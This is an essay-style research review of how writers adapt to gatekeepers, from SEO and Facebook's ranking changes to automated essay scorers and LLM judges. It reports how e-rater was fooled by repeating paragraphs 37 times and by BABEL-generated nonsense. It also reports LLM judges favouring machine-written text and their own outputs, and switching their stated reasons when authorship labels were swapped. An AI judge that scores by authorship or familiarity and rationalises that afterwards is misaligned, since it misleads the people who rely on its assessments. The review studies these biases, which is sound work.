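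Writers are often adapting to a guess about what Google rewards. Sato ran one of her articles through Semrush, an SEO tool, which recommended shorter paragraphs and simpler words and flagged dozens of her sentences. She rewrote the piece until most of the warnings disappeared and found the result clinical and stiff. Google's spokesperson told her that many sites do well without extensive SEO and that the company tries to reward pages made for people. If that is right, some of the sameness of web pages comes from SEO advice rather than from how Google actually ranks pages. The planted texts in *Driving the Herd* had a similar effect.

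### Headlines and Facebook posts

News headlines have also changed, but the cause is much less certain. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million headlines published over two decades by English-language outlets around the world, and found that they became longer, more negative and more like clickbait. According to a summary by the news service idw, this happened at outlets of both high and low journalistic quality, and possible causes include cheaper online publishing, a general change in style and stronger competition. Algorithms could have contributed to any of these, but the trend alone doesn't show how much they influenced headlines and how much readers did through their choice of what to click.

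Facebook gives a better test, because it changed its ranking on known dates. In January 2018 it began to favour posts that led to what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drawing on internal documents for *The Wall Street Journal*. Facebook's measure of success gave a like one point and a significant comment 30. Arguments produce a lot of comments, so posts that started them could score well. In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A political party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and it blamed the new algorithm.

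The Polish case is unusually direct because the party named both the change and its cause. But the party was estimating changes in its own posts, and a party that wants to attack its opponents may be glad to blame an algorithm. BuzzFeed, which depended on Facebook for traffic, also had its own reasons to complain. Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but this period followed violent clashes over Catalan independence. A comparison of the same parties' posts on Facebook and on a platform whose ranking had not changed would be more convincing.

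Other data from the period mostly show which posts spread, not whether anyone wrote differently. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry … News Feed* (2019) reported that articles on divisive topics did better after the change, based on figures from the tracking company NewsWhip. In the United States, Republican party pages gained more interactions than Democratic ones, although Democrats posted more often. The researchers who found this told Engadget (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*) that they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

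The most careful study of Facebook's changes, *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025), compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits to the same sites from Twitter, whose algorithm did not change. After Facebook began demoting engagement bait (posts that beg for likes, comments or shares) in December 2017, visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to Twitter, though the result is only marginally significant. Newer sites lost more, and those better at SEO recovered sooner. The study found no measurable effect of Facebook's much better-known change in January 2018, but its data end two months later.

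That last result seems to conflict with what publishers reported. LittleThings, which published feel-good stories for women, closed in February 2018 and blamed the new algorithm. Its chief executive said unpaid traffic from Facebook had dropped by 75%, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?*. Both may be true, since an average across 136 news sites may not reflect a steep loss of traffic at a different kind of site. A closure also narrows the range of what people publish, even if nobody adapts their work to the algorithm.

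### Videos and songs

In 2012 YouTube began to give more weight to watch time than to clicks. Creators exchange theories about such changes, and Sophie Bishop, a media scholar who studied beauty vloggers, called this "algorithmic gossip". It works much like SEO advice, and it can spread even if the theories are wrong.

Platform rules can make creators' work less alike. The economist Anna Kerkhof studied about one million YouTube videos under a rule that allowed several advertising breaks only in videos longer than ten minutes. She found that the chance to show more advertisements made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to duplicate popular content. Viewers who dislike advertisements can easily leave a video that resembles many others, so creators who show more advertisements have a reason to make something different. The rule concerned payment, not ranking, but because the study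 used the ten-minute cut-off, it is better evidence of cause than most accounts of how YouTube's algorithm changed videos.

Song introductions began to get shorter before streaming, which is the popular explanation for the change, but streaming may have kept the trend going. The musicologist Hubert Léveillé Gauvin measured 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average introduction had shrunk from more than 20 seconds to about five. Spotify pays for a play only after 30 seconds, which gives musicians a reason to reach the voice or the chorus quickly, but it did not reach the United States until 2011. Streaming did not start the preference for short songs either, because radio and vinyl singles favoured songs of about three minutes well before streaming existed.

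### Essays written for scoring software

Automated essay scoring is the closest of these cases to an LLM judge, because a program marks a person's prose. One of the best-known programs is e-rater, made by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools. Before LLMs, e-rater counted errors in grammar and spelling, measured how long and how common the words were, and estimated the number and length of an essay's parts. It weighted these features so that its marks would agree with human examiners' marks. The features are signs of good writing in ordinary essays, but a writer can produce all of them without having anything to say.

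ETS tested this weakness itself. For a study published in 2001, its researchers invited experts to write essays that would fool e-rater. One expert wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and the program gave the essay top marks. In 2014 Les Perelman, who had taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the BABEL Generator with a group of students. It takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. Commercial scoring programs gave these essays high marks.

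Such stunts prove that a program can be fooled, but they aren't evidence that test-takers wrote nonsense. Most had good reason not to, because a human examiner also marked GRE essays. A more modest response was to memorise stock passages that fit almost any question and make an essay longer. ETS researchers call these passages "shell language".

Human markers can reward length too. In 2005 Perelman looked at sample essays from the SAT, the American college admissions test, which people were marking quickly and in large numbers. He found that he could usually guess the mark from the length alone. Students who wrote long essays for e-rater might also have got higher marks from a tired examiner.

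### When the formula stops paying

A formula can lose its value if a gatekeeper's operators change the rules. Bevendorff and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly at Google. After two updates in August and September 2022, major sites had fewer pages in the results and several spam sites disappeared. Pages with many affiliate links then gradually came back until the next update. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the researchers could not tell whether Bing had caused the drop. Facebook demoted engagement bait to make that formula less effective. In spring 2020 it also stopped boosting political and health posts based on how widely people might reshare them, after tests showed that the change reduced false content.

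These updates work a little like selection that favours rare traits, because a trick draws attention once many people use it. But they come late and need staff who look for the problem. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend Facebook's 2020 change if it would reduce engagement.

Search can also encourage writing on unusual subjects. Catherine Cusick runs a guide for self-employed people and cannot compete for a query like "LLC", the American term for a limited liability company. She told Sato that she aims instead at "How to pay yourself from a single member LLC", which few people search for and few sites answer. Stimac Bailey also looks for subjects with little competition. Search engines bring such pages readers they could hardly have found otherwise, so the same ranking that makes headphone reviews alike can push small publishers towards different topics.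 Their pages may still share a structure, since a page on a rare subject can follow the usual template.

Some creators write one page for search engines and another for people. Cusick wants a page that satisfies search engines and leads readers to one she writes for people. Sato reports in *A storefront for robots* that the shop owner Jennifer Dziura keeps two blogs, "one for humans and one for robots". Other creators refuse to adapt. When an SEO consultant told Stimac Bailey to leave the table of contents open on her pages, she kept it closed because she likes it that way. Refusal is easier for someone with an established audience. In a 2024 Marketplace interview, *Google Search may be the most powerful arbiter of internet content*, Sato wondered how much good work goes unseen because it does not suit Google. Such work is hard to count, and studies of search results will miss it.

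### What carries over to LLM judges

LLM judges should defeat the crudest tricks. A model that responds to a text's meaning is less likely than e-rater to reward 37 copies of the same paragraphs, and matching keywords should matter less. The competitions run by Nachimovsky and Raiber give an early hint of this. Half of them used a ranking program built on BERT, an early language model that takes account of context, and half used an older type that combines several measured features. About two thirds of the winning texts came first for all three versions of a query with the older type, compared with fewer than 9% with BERT. BERT's rankings also depended more on the query's wording, which is a drawback in a program meant to judge meaning.

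The habit of copying winners does carry over, because it depends on what writers can see and not on how the judge works. Students converged on winning texts under both programs. *CHASE* (2026) suggests that rankings can also become a poorer guide to quality when an LLM does the judging. In this simulation, one LLM rewrote documents over 20 rounds to improve their ranking by a second LLM, and a third judged their quality. The features that helped documents rank well became less closely tied to quality, though the effect varied widely across the six subject areas. Documents rewritten for no particular goal did not show the same pattern. Because LLMs filled all three roles, the study shows how optimising for an LLM can change texts, but not how far people would do the same.

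The comparison between platform algorithms and AI gatekeepers is weakest on audience reactions. Facebook's ranking depended on comments and shares, so a political party that turned negative was partly responding to what its followers reacted to. An LLM scores a grant proposal or a résumé without any such reactions. If writers converge on what it scores highly, they may be converging on qualities that no group of readers values.

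Creators judged by an LLM also get less feedback in some ways, and more in others, than those ranked by a search engine. The students saw every rival's text and rank after each round, while most applicants never learn why they failed. But a writer who expects an LLM to judge her work can ask the same model, or a similar one, to score her drafts as often as she likes, whereas a blogger in 2023 could only guess at Google's ranking with a tool like Semrush.

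## What do AI judges prefer, and do they share the same preferences?

A writer who tests her drafts on one model learns little about how a gatekeeper running another model will judge them, unless the two models have similar preferences. If AI judges do share preferences, everyone who adapts to one will change their work in roughly the same direction. The most direct tests of what LLMs prefer give them two texts on the same subject, one by a person and one by a model, and ask them to choose.

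### Machine prose against human prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, ran this test on 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were product descriptions from a shopping site, the papers' own abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a rival text for every item. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract. For films, the models got only the title and year and relied on what they had learned in training.

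The same five models then acted as judges. They had to recommend one of two products, one of two papers for a literature review, or one of two films to buy. They usually picked the option with the machine-written description, even though both descriptions were of the same item, so the item itself gave them little reason to favour either.

This preference alone doesn't show bias, because the machine's text might be better. So the researchers had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices without knowing who had written what. They counted as bias only the amount by which the LLMs' preference for machine text exceeded the assistants'.

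| Machine text | Chosen by people | Chosen by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so much of the LLMs' preference for them may be justified. For products, people and LLMs disagreed about which text was better, and their preferences for GPT-4's descriptions differed by 53 percentage points.

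The human baseline came from only six people, who could answer "no preference", while the LLMs had to choose. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the raw counts. For GPT-4's abstracts, people chose the machine's text 167 times and the human's 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The preprint reports this as 60% for the machine, which in effect counts undecided answers as votes against it. Excluding those answers raises the figure to 65% and narrows the gap between people and LLMs. For GPT-4's product descriptions, excluding them raises the figure only from 28% to 30%, so undecided answers cannot explain the large gap there.

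In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the study had found a bias against humans. The judges weren't told who wrote each text, so they may have responded to surface patterns in style. Human texts, especially amateur ones, may also be less polished, and a preference for clear, concise prose could be a preference for good communication. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They had used human judges to account for differences in quality. They accepted that the LLMs might be reacting to style, in a kind of halo effect, but argued that prose style is poor evidence that a product is better.

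Yu's explanation, that the judges reward a style, is in one way more worrying for human writers, because they can learn that style and may change how they write to suit the judges. If judges instead detected human authorship and penalized it, writers could only respond by using an AI.

### One taste or many

Because the same five models wrote the texts and judged them, the study's data can also show whether each model favours its own prose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid trials and fitted this model to them:

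y = μ + a + b + γ·[own model] + e

Here y is the share of comparisons in which one judge chose one writer's text over the human text, and μ is the average of y. The term a measures how much the judges overall favor that writer's text, and b measures how much that judge favors machine text in general. The bracket is 1 when the writer and the judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference, the extra share a judge gives its own text. The last term, e, is noise. With five writers and five judges, γ is the average of the five cases where a model judged itself minus the average of the other twenty.

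Those two averages were 78.8% and 77.5% on products, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was slightly negative on abstracts, 5.4 points on films, and 1.9 points over all three. To see whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' identities in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large (p = 0.14). The test would almost certainly have detected a five-point premium but could easily have missed a two-point one.

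The shared preference was much larger. Each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and has declared that the question bears on its business. But the underlying counts are public, and the result comes from a simple comparison of averages.

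Self-preference and a shared taste would affect writers differently. If every model favoured its own prose, job applicants would have reason to write like whichever model the firm used for screening, such as Claude or Gemini. Writers would need to know which model each gatekeeper used, but several styles could survive. If the models shared a taste, writers would have no such reason to vary their style between gatekeepers. Self-preference could still narrow writing if most gatekeepers used the same company's model.

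### The advantage of using the employer's model

A study of hiring seems to point the other way, but it does not show that using the employer's own model helps applicants more than using another company's model would. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written résumés.

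The study began with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before LLMs were in wide use. Models rewrote only the summary at the top of each résumé, keeping it to a similar length. An AI judge then saw two summaries of the same candidate and chose the stronger. After the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, the larger models still favoured their own summaries over the human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. With a gap of 82 points, a model chooses its own summary about 91% of the time. Three of the models kept choosing their own summaries even where human annotators thought the human version was better.

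The shortlisting figure comes from a simulation. In each run, five candidates each entered two résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the judge, and the ten résumés competed for four interviews. Without bias, each kind would have won two interviews on average. The judge's summaries would have the same advantage whether the judge favoured machine prose in general or only its own.

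When models judged summaries by other models, the results looked more like a shared taste for DeepSeek-V3's writing than self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly preferred them to its own too. After the controls for style, DeepSeek-V3 still had a modest self-preference, GPT-4o had none against Llama and favoured DeepSeek-V3's text over its own, and Llama had little. When human judgments of quality replaced the style controls, no self-preference between models was statistically significant, though the estimates were imprecise. The study found a strong bias against human text but only weak evidence that judges favour their own model in particular.

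### Newer judges

The AI judges in these studies are old models. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Laurito and colleagues, with human texts and human judges, on models released in 2026. The more recent experiments compare machine texts with one another, so they can show whether newer judges agree with one another but not whether those judges still prefer machine prose to human prose.

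In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates across ten jobs. Nine of the models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the letters. When the judges received only the letters, their rankings of the writers correlated at 0.63 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. Every judge disfavoured the two small models that an applicant might run on a laptop.

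The judges' preferences among letter writers mattered less when they also saw the candidate's CV. The best-liked writer's average advantage shrank by almost three quarters. Agreement about the writers fell to 0.27, though the judges still agreed closely about the candidates. Style may therefore matter most when a gatekeeper has little other information. Self-preference was easier to see when the CV was included. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the most, followed by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

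These preferences could change who gets ahead. In the worst combination of writing models and judge, about two of 25 well-matched candidates fell behind weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Pagan and colleagues traced the judges' preferences mostly to readability and to how closely a letter's meaning matched the job advertisement. A close match is partly a merit in a cover letter, so the preferences the judges share are not entirely arbitrary.

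Of three more recent models, two still favoured their own writing, while the third scored its own lower than expected. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each write a text for each of 30 briefs, from economics notes to travel reports, and then score all 90 texts for writing quality out of ten. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own texts 0.34 points more than predicted from how harshly it scores in general and how well its texts score in general. Gemini 4 Argon gave its own 0.55 points more than predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave its own 0.28 points less. With only three models, each prediction rests on six pairings of a judge with another model's texts, so one unusual pairing could affect all three estimates.

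Results are typically this mixed. In one test described in Żatuchin's survey of earlier work, 20 judges compared pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own output while nine marked it down. In other experiments, judges favoured models from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 points. Some judges therefore favour their own model's output on some tasks, but too inconsistently to assume that each gatekeeper will pull writers towards its own model's style.

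Judges can also share preferences unrelated to machine prose. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a group of eight LLM evaluators gave higher marks to text in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than to text in English, French or Italian. With the same pass mark for every language, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Two larger judges showed the same pattern.

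AI judges with the same preferences can still differ in how strictly they mark. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which compared LLM and human ratings of AI output in global health, found GPT-5 much harsher than people and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more lenient. If a gatekeeper picks the ten best submissions, a uniformly harsh judge and a uniformly lenient one can choose the same ten. But if there is a fixed pass mark, the harsh judge accepts fewer works and may create stronger selection pressure.

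### What the judges may be responding to

The leading explanation for both self-preference and the shared taste is familiarity. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how badly a text fits those predictions. If a model gave every word in a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and if it gave every word one in two, the perplexity would be 2. According to *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), human text generally has a higher perplexity than text the model wrote, and human text edited by a model falls in between.

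Wataoka and colleagues found that LLM judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them (text with lower perplexity), regardless of who wrote it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) points out that changing the judge may therefore not remove the bias, because the same text can be predictable to models with similar training. That would also explain why Żatuchin found so little self-preference in the older data. A model's own prose should be the most predictable to it, but another model's prose may be almost as predictable.

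Familiarity probably explains only part of the preference for machine text. In the preprint by Laurito and colleagues, a small model, Qwen1.5-4B, chose machine text only 50% to 56% of the time, close to chance. In the hiring study, the smallest Llama model showed no significant preference for its own summaries over human ones. Much machine prose should be predictable to small models too, so a judge may need enough skill for that predictability to produce a preference. Or their tendency to choose by position may be hiding the preference.

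Position bias, which means choosing a text because of where it appears, can make a strong preference look weak. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time, whatever it says, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. If this judge sees each pair in both orders, the machine-written text wins only 58% of the time. Żatuchin examined 27 runs that recorded judges' choices by position. The first text won between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run position decided the result for 40% of items.

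In one case, position bias made a judge appear to dislike its own writing. Llama 3.1 70B's raw preference for its own product descriptions was 19.5 points lower than for other models' descriptions. But position decided 72% of the choices involving its own text, compared with 26% of the others. Among choices that stayed the same in both orders, its own descriptions did slightly better than other models'. Position bias can make a gatekeeper's choices arbitrary, but it doesn't push writers towards any style as long as the order is unrelated to how people write.

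If AI judges favor longer text, writers could respond by writing more. In *AI–AI bias*, the models' abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones when no limit was set, so the researchers asked for a matching word count. The LLMs still preferred machine abstracts more often than people did. The researchers describe no such limit for products, where the gap was largest, so length may explain some of that gap. Xu and colleagues limited the length of the summaries, controlled for the remaining differences, and still found a strong preference.

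None of these experiments isolated the effect of a confident tone. The closest comparison is in the 2024 preprint. One prompt asked for a product description that would attract buyers, and the results tended to overstate the product. A second prompt dropped this request and also withheld the product's title. Excluding Qwen1.5-4B, the judges chose GPT-4's descriptions about 87% of the time with either prompt, but the average for GPT-3.5's descriptions fell from 69% with the first prompt to 62% with the second. Sales talk may help some texts. In the hiring study, most of the preference remained after controlling for emotional tone and for language that signals status and confidence.

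Controlling for the number of long or positive words can miss whether a summary is persuasive, so the estimate of self-preference may still include some real difference in quality. Rewriting both texts in one style is a more direct test, and in an experiment that Żatuchin describes, it cut self-preference by a third to a half. Researchers can also use questions whose answers they can check. On these, much of the self-preference of strong judges was deserved because their answers were right. Neither method works as well for an essay or a film summary, where style is part of the quality and there is no answer key.

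### When the judge sees a name

Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change only what the judge believes about its author. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 ways. The study took 30 of these in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own version of each, and asked 556 people and 13 LLMs which version better matched the intended style.

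Without labels, the LLMs chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time and people chose it 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, the LLMs chose it only 29.8% of the time. With the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's version was presented as the human one, they chose it 64.1% of the time. The labels shifted the LLMs' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7.

One exercise requires writing without the letter "e", a rule anyone can check. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. LLMs chose this version in 29% of cases when it was labeled as AI-written and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written, while people were less likely to choose it under the human label. The LLMs also changed their reasons to fit. In a second experiment with 14 models, about three in ten of their arguments about following the rules of a style switched to favor the other text when the labels were swapped.

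The unlabelled result is an important exception to AI judges' preference for machine-written prose. These judges were matching texts to unusual styles, and one of the texts was often by a celebrated author, whereas the judges in *AI–AI bias* were choosing between products. A preference for machine-written advertisements may not carry over to literary writing.

Popov found much smaller label effects in the latest models. In his first experiment, the three judges scored four documents that he had written without AI, under six filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Claude". On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the AI-labelled files 0.09 points out of ten lower than the plain and human-named files, Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher. All three judges gave the 90 machine-written texts slightly lower scores under AI labels than under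 human names. A filename is a weaker hint than an explicit statement of authorship, and scoring is a different task from making a forced choice, so the smaller effects don't necessarily mean that newer models are less sensitive to labels.

The effect of a filename also depended on the document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored Popov's short economics answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but scored his book extract 0.56 points lower. Uploading a file instead of pasting its name and text into the prompt also changed the effect. Writers could hardly learn a rule for naming files from such inconsistent results.

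If the earlier findings hold in combination, AI judges may give the highest rewards in ordinary prose to machine-like writing under a human name. That would favour people who imitate the style, or who use an AI without saying so, over those who disclose its help. However, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) suggests that recent models may not need a label to tell who wrote a text. If recognising an AI author triggers the same penalty as a label, newer judges could penalise the prose that GPT-4 and its contemporaries preferred.

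## Do people change their work when they know a machine will judge it?

Few writers know what an AI judge prefers, so most who adapt to one are guessing. In experiments, people described themselves differently when they expected an AI rather than a person to assess them, and in one case they also changed what they wrote.

### Presenting oneself to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, mostly about job or college applications, with 13,342 participants. When people expected an AI to assess them, they emphasised analytical traits and played down intuition and emotion.

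In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers did not describe the task, so nothing about it suggested that logic would work better than instinct. On scales from 1 to 7, people who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical than those who expected a human one (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which means that a random member of the AI group would rate their approach as more analytical than a random member of the other group about 62% of the time.

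The gap was 0.30 standard deviations among 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population, and larger for younger people. Among 278 freelancers who applied for an event-planning job on Upwork, the gap was 0.25. That was the only experiment with real job applicants, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and the result barely reached statistical significance.

In another study, some people described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. At least four days later, participants answered again, many for a different assessor.

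Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer who wanted candidates with an analytical score above 6. By this standard, 27% of participants would get the job if they expected an AI to assess them but not if they expected a person. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. However, the employer is hypothetical and accepts people's answers as true. Answers also vary from day to day, so some people would cross any cut-off by chance.

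In four further experiments, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. In the first experiment, the ranking determined who could join an exclusive pool of research participants. Each participant's ranks for the four analytical attributes add up to between 10, if all four come first, and 26, if all four come last. The table gives the median of these sums, so lower numbers mean that participants described themselves as more analytical.

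| Participants | Person judges | AI judges | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 18 | 16 | none |
| 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI judges, but participants first considered how they might be wrong about it) |
| 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI judges, but participants first wrote why it might value intuition) |
| 2,370 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI judges first, but a person makes the final decision) |

These effects are small, but the second and third experiments show that they are caused by what people believe about the AI. Changing only those beliefs made the effect disappear or reverse. Some of the reversal may be compliance, since the instructions in the third experiment called the usual belief about AI a misjudgment. The fourth experiment suggests that an employer's promise that a human will make the final decision weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

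Applicants may be wrong to believe that AI assessors favour analytical people. The LLM judges in the previous section tended to favour machine-like prose in product descriptions and résumés, but that doesn't show that they favour analytical people. Applicants may be hiding their intuition from a system that would have scored it highly, much as bloggers follow SEO advice that Google says they do not need. Applicants may also change their behaviour without being told that an algorithm will assess them. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a game-based hiring test. The company had not said who assessed them, but most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more.

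Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), an article on the research, warns that candidates present a "potentially more homogeneous" version of themselves. De Bellis puts it more strongly in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025): "We become what we believe AI wants to see". But the experiments compare averages, and a higher average does not make people more alike. If everyone claimed to be half a point more analytical, the differences between them would stay the same. Candidates would become more alike only if the less analytical ones raised their claims by more than the rest.

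The studies show that a widely shared belief about AI can lead many people to change how they present themselves in similar ways, even when the AI gives them no feedback. They do not show that anyone's work changes, and rewriting a chapter takes far more effort than describing yourself as logical. The finding most relevant to professional creators is that people also presented themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks when they expected an AI to judge them, but that analysis was exploratory and relied on self-reports.

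### Writing captions for ChatGPT

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether work changes too. In November 2024 they paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs of everyday scenes, in 150 to 400 characters each. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and told the rest that a graduate student would. For both groups, the criteria were how interesting, effortful and accurate a caption was. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus. The same share of captions won the bonus under either grader, so leniency from ChatGPT would not have made it easier to win.

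People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). ChatGPT scored their captions lower than the other group's, at 6.05 points out of 9 on average against 6.32, but three graduate students who graded every caption slightly preferred them, by 5.07 to 4.97. Both ChatGPT and the students favored longer captions, the students more strongly. After Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, the ChatGPT group's captions scored lower with both, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

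This adjustment is open to question, since people wrote more because they expected an AI, and the added detail may be part of what makes a caption good. The experiment shows that people wrote longer captions for ChatGPT and that these were worse than other captions of similar length, but it does not show that they were worse overall.

In the same experiment, people who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions pasted text into 20.1% of them, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests that they used outside tools, including AI, more. But their captions were longer even when they had pasted nothing. Expecting an AI judge seems to have led people both to write more themselves and to seek help more often.

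Almog and colleagues suggest that participants wrote shorter captions for a human grader because they assumed that people prefer concise writing. If so, they were wrong, since an extra 100 characters earned about one more point from the student graders but only half a point from ChatGPT. Participants may also have taken more care for a person. They reported being happier with a high mark from a human grader than from ChatGPT.

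The closest professional parallel is piecework, such as captioning stock photographs. Novelists and journalists could adapt less than these participants did, because they have reputations to protect and perhaps styles they are reluctant to give up. They could also adapt more, because they may depend on the gatekeeper for their income and have months to study it. The captioners received no marks along the way, so unlike the students in the ranking competitions, they could not correct mistaken ideas about what was winning. Institutions have a strong financial reason to use AI judges, whatever the effect on writers. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day of programming, and $6,480 with student graders.

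### Writing so as not to look like AI

AI detectors have the opposite effect on writers from LLM judges that rate machine-like prose highly. If a teacher or publisher acts on a detector's score, writers have a reason to avoid anything that resembles AI text, including habits they had long before chatbots existed.

There is little experimental evidence that detectors change how people write. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot's help, and 12 of them read a notice that a detector would scan the result. The notice made little difference to how they worked. On average, about 95% of their text matched the chatbot's word for word, compared with 98% for the others, and the two groups' vocabulary and sentence structure did not differ on any measure. But when 251 judges were shown pairs of pieces and asked which was "written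 by a human", they chose the warned writer's 54% of the time. That result is statistically significant only if all 1,999 choices are treated as independent. Because the choices involved just 41 texts, a few writers could account for the result. The writers also faced no consequences if the detector flagged their work.

Accounts from outside the laboratory describe larger changes. Pal (2026) reports in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that detectors are leading writers to rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. Hollandbeck (2026) describes in *Contrariwise* people who insert typos to prove that a person wrote the text. The habit also appears in Chinese. In *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了……*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) jokes about writers who avoid dashes, colons and words like "however" until a paragraph becomes one breathless sentence.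 These accounts show that some writers do this, but not how many.

The word "delve" provides some harder evidence. It became rarer in scientific abstracts after researchers pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused it, according to work cited in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam (Mezeklieva, 2026). "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracted less attention, kept spreading. The contrast suggests that writers, or people editing AI drafts, were avoiding "delve" because of its association with ChatGPT.

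Much of this avoidance is aimed at suspicious people rather than at software, and people disagree about what AI writing looks like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed high-school and undergraduate students in Vermont and collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as AI-generated. Over 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes recognise AI text. Some said it used fancy words and long sentences, while others said it used plain words and short sentences. Some looked for mistakes and others for a lack of them. Students often associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, whereas Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language.

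Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often become suspicious when a text doesn't fit its setting, such as when a text message contains a dash or an encyclopedia contains praise. A writer who wants to seem human therefore has to meet the expectations of each setting, and an unusual style can count against her even if she didn't use AI.

### False accusations and who bears them

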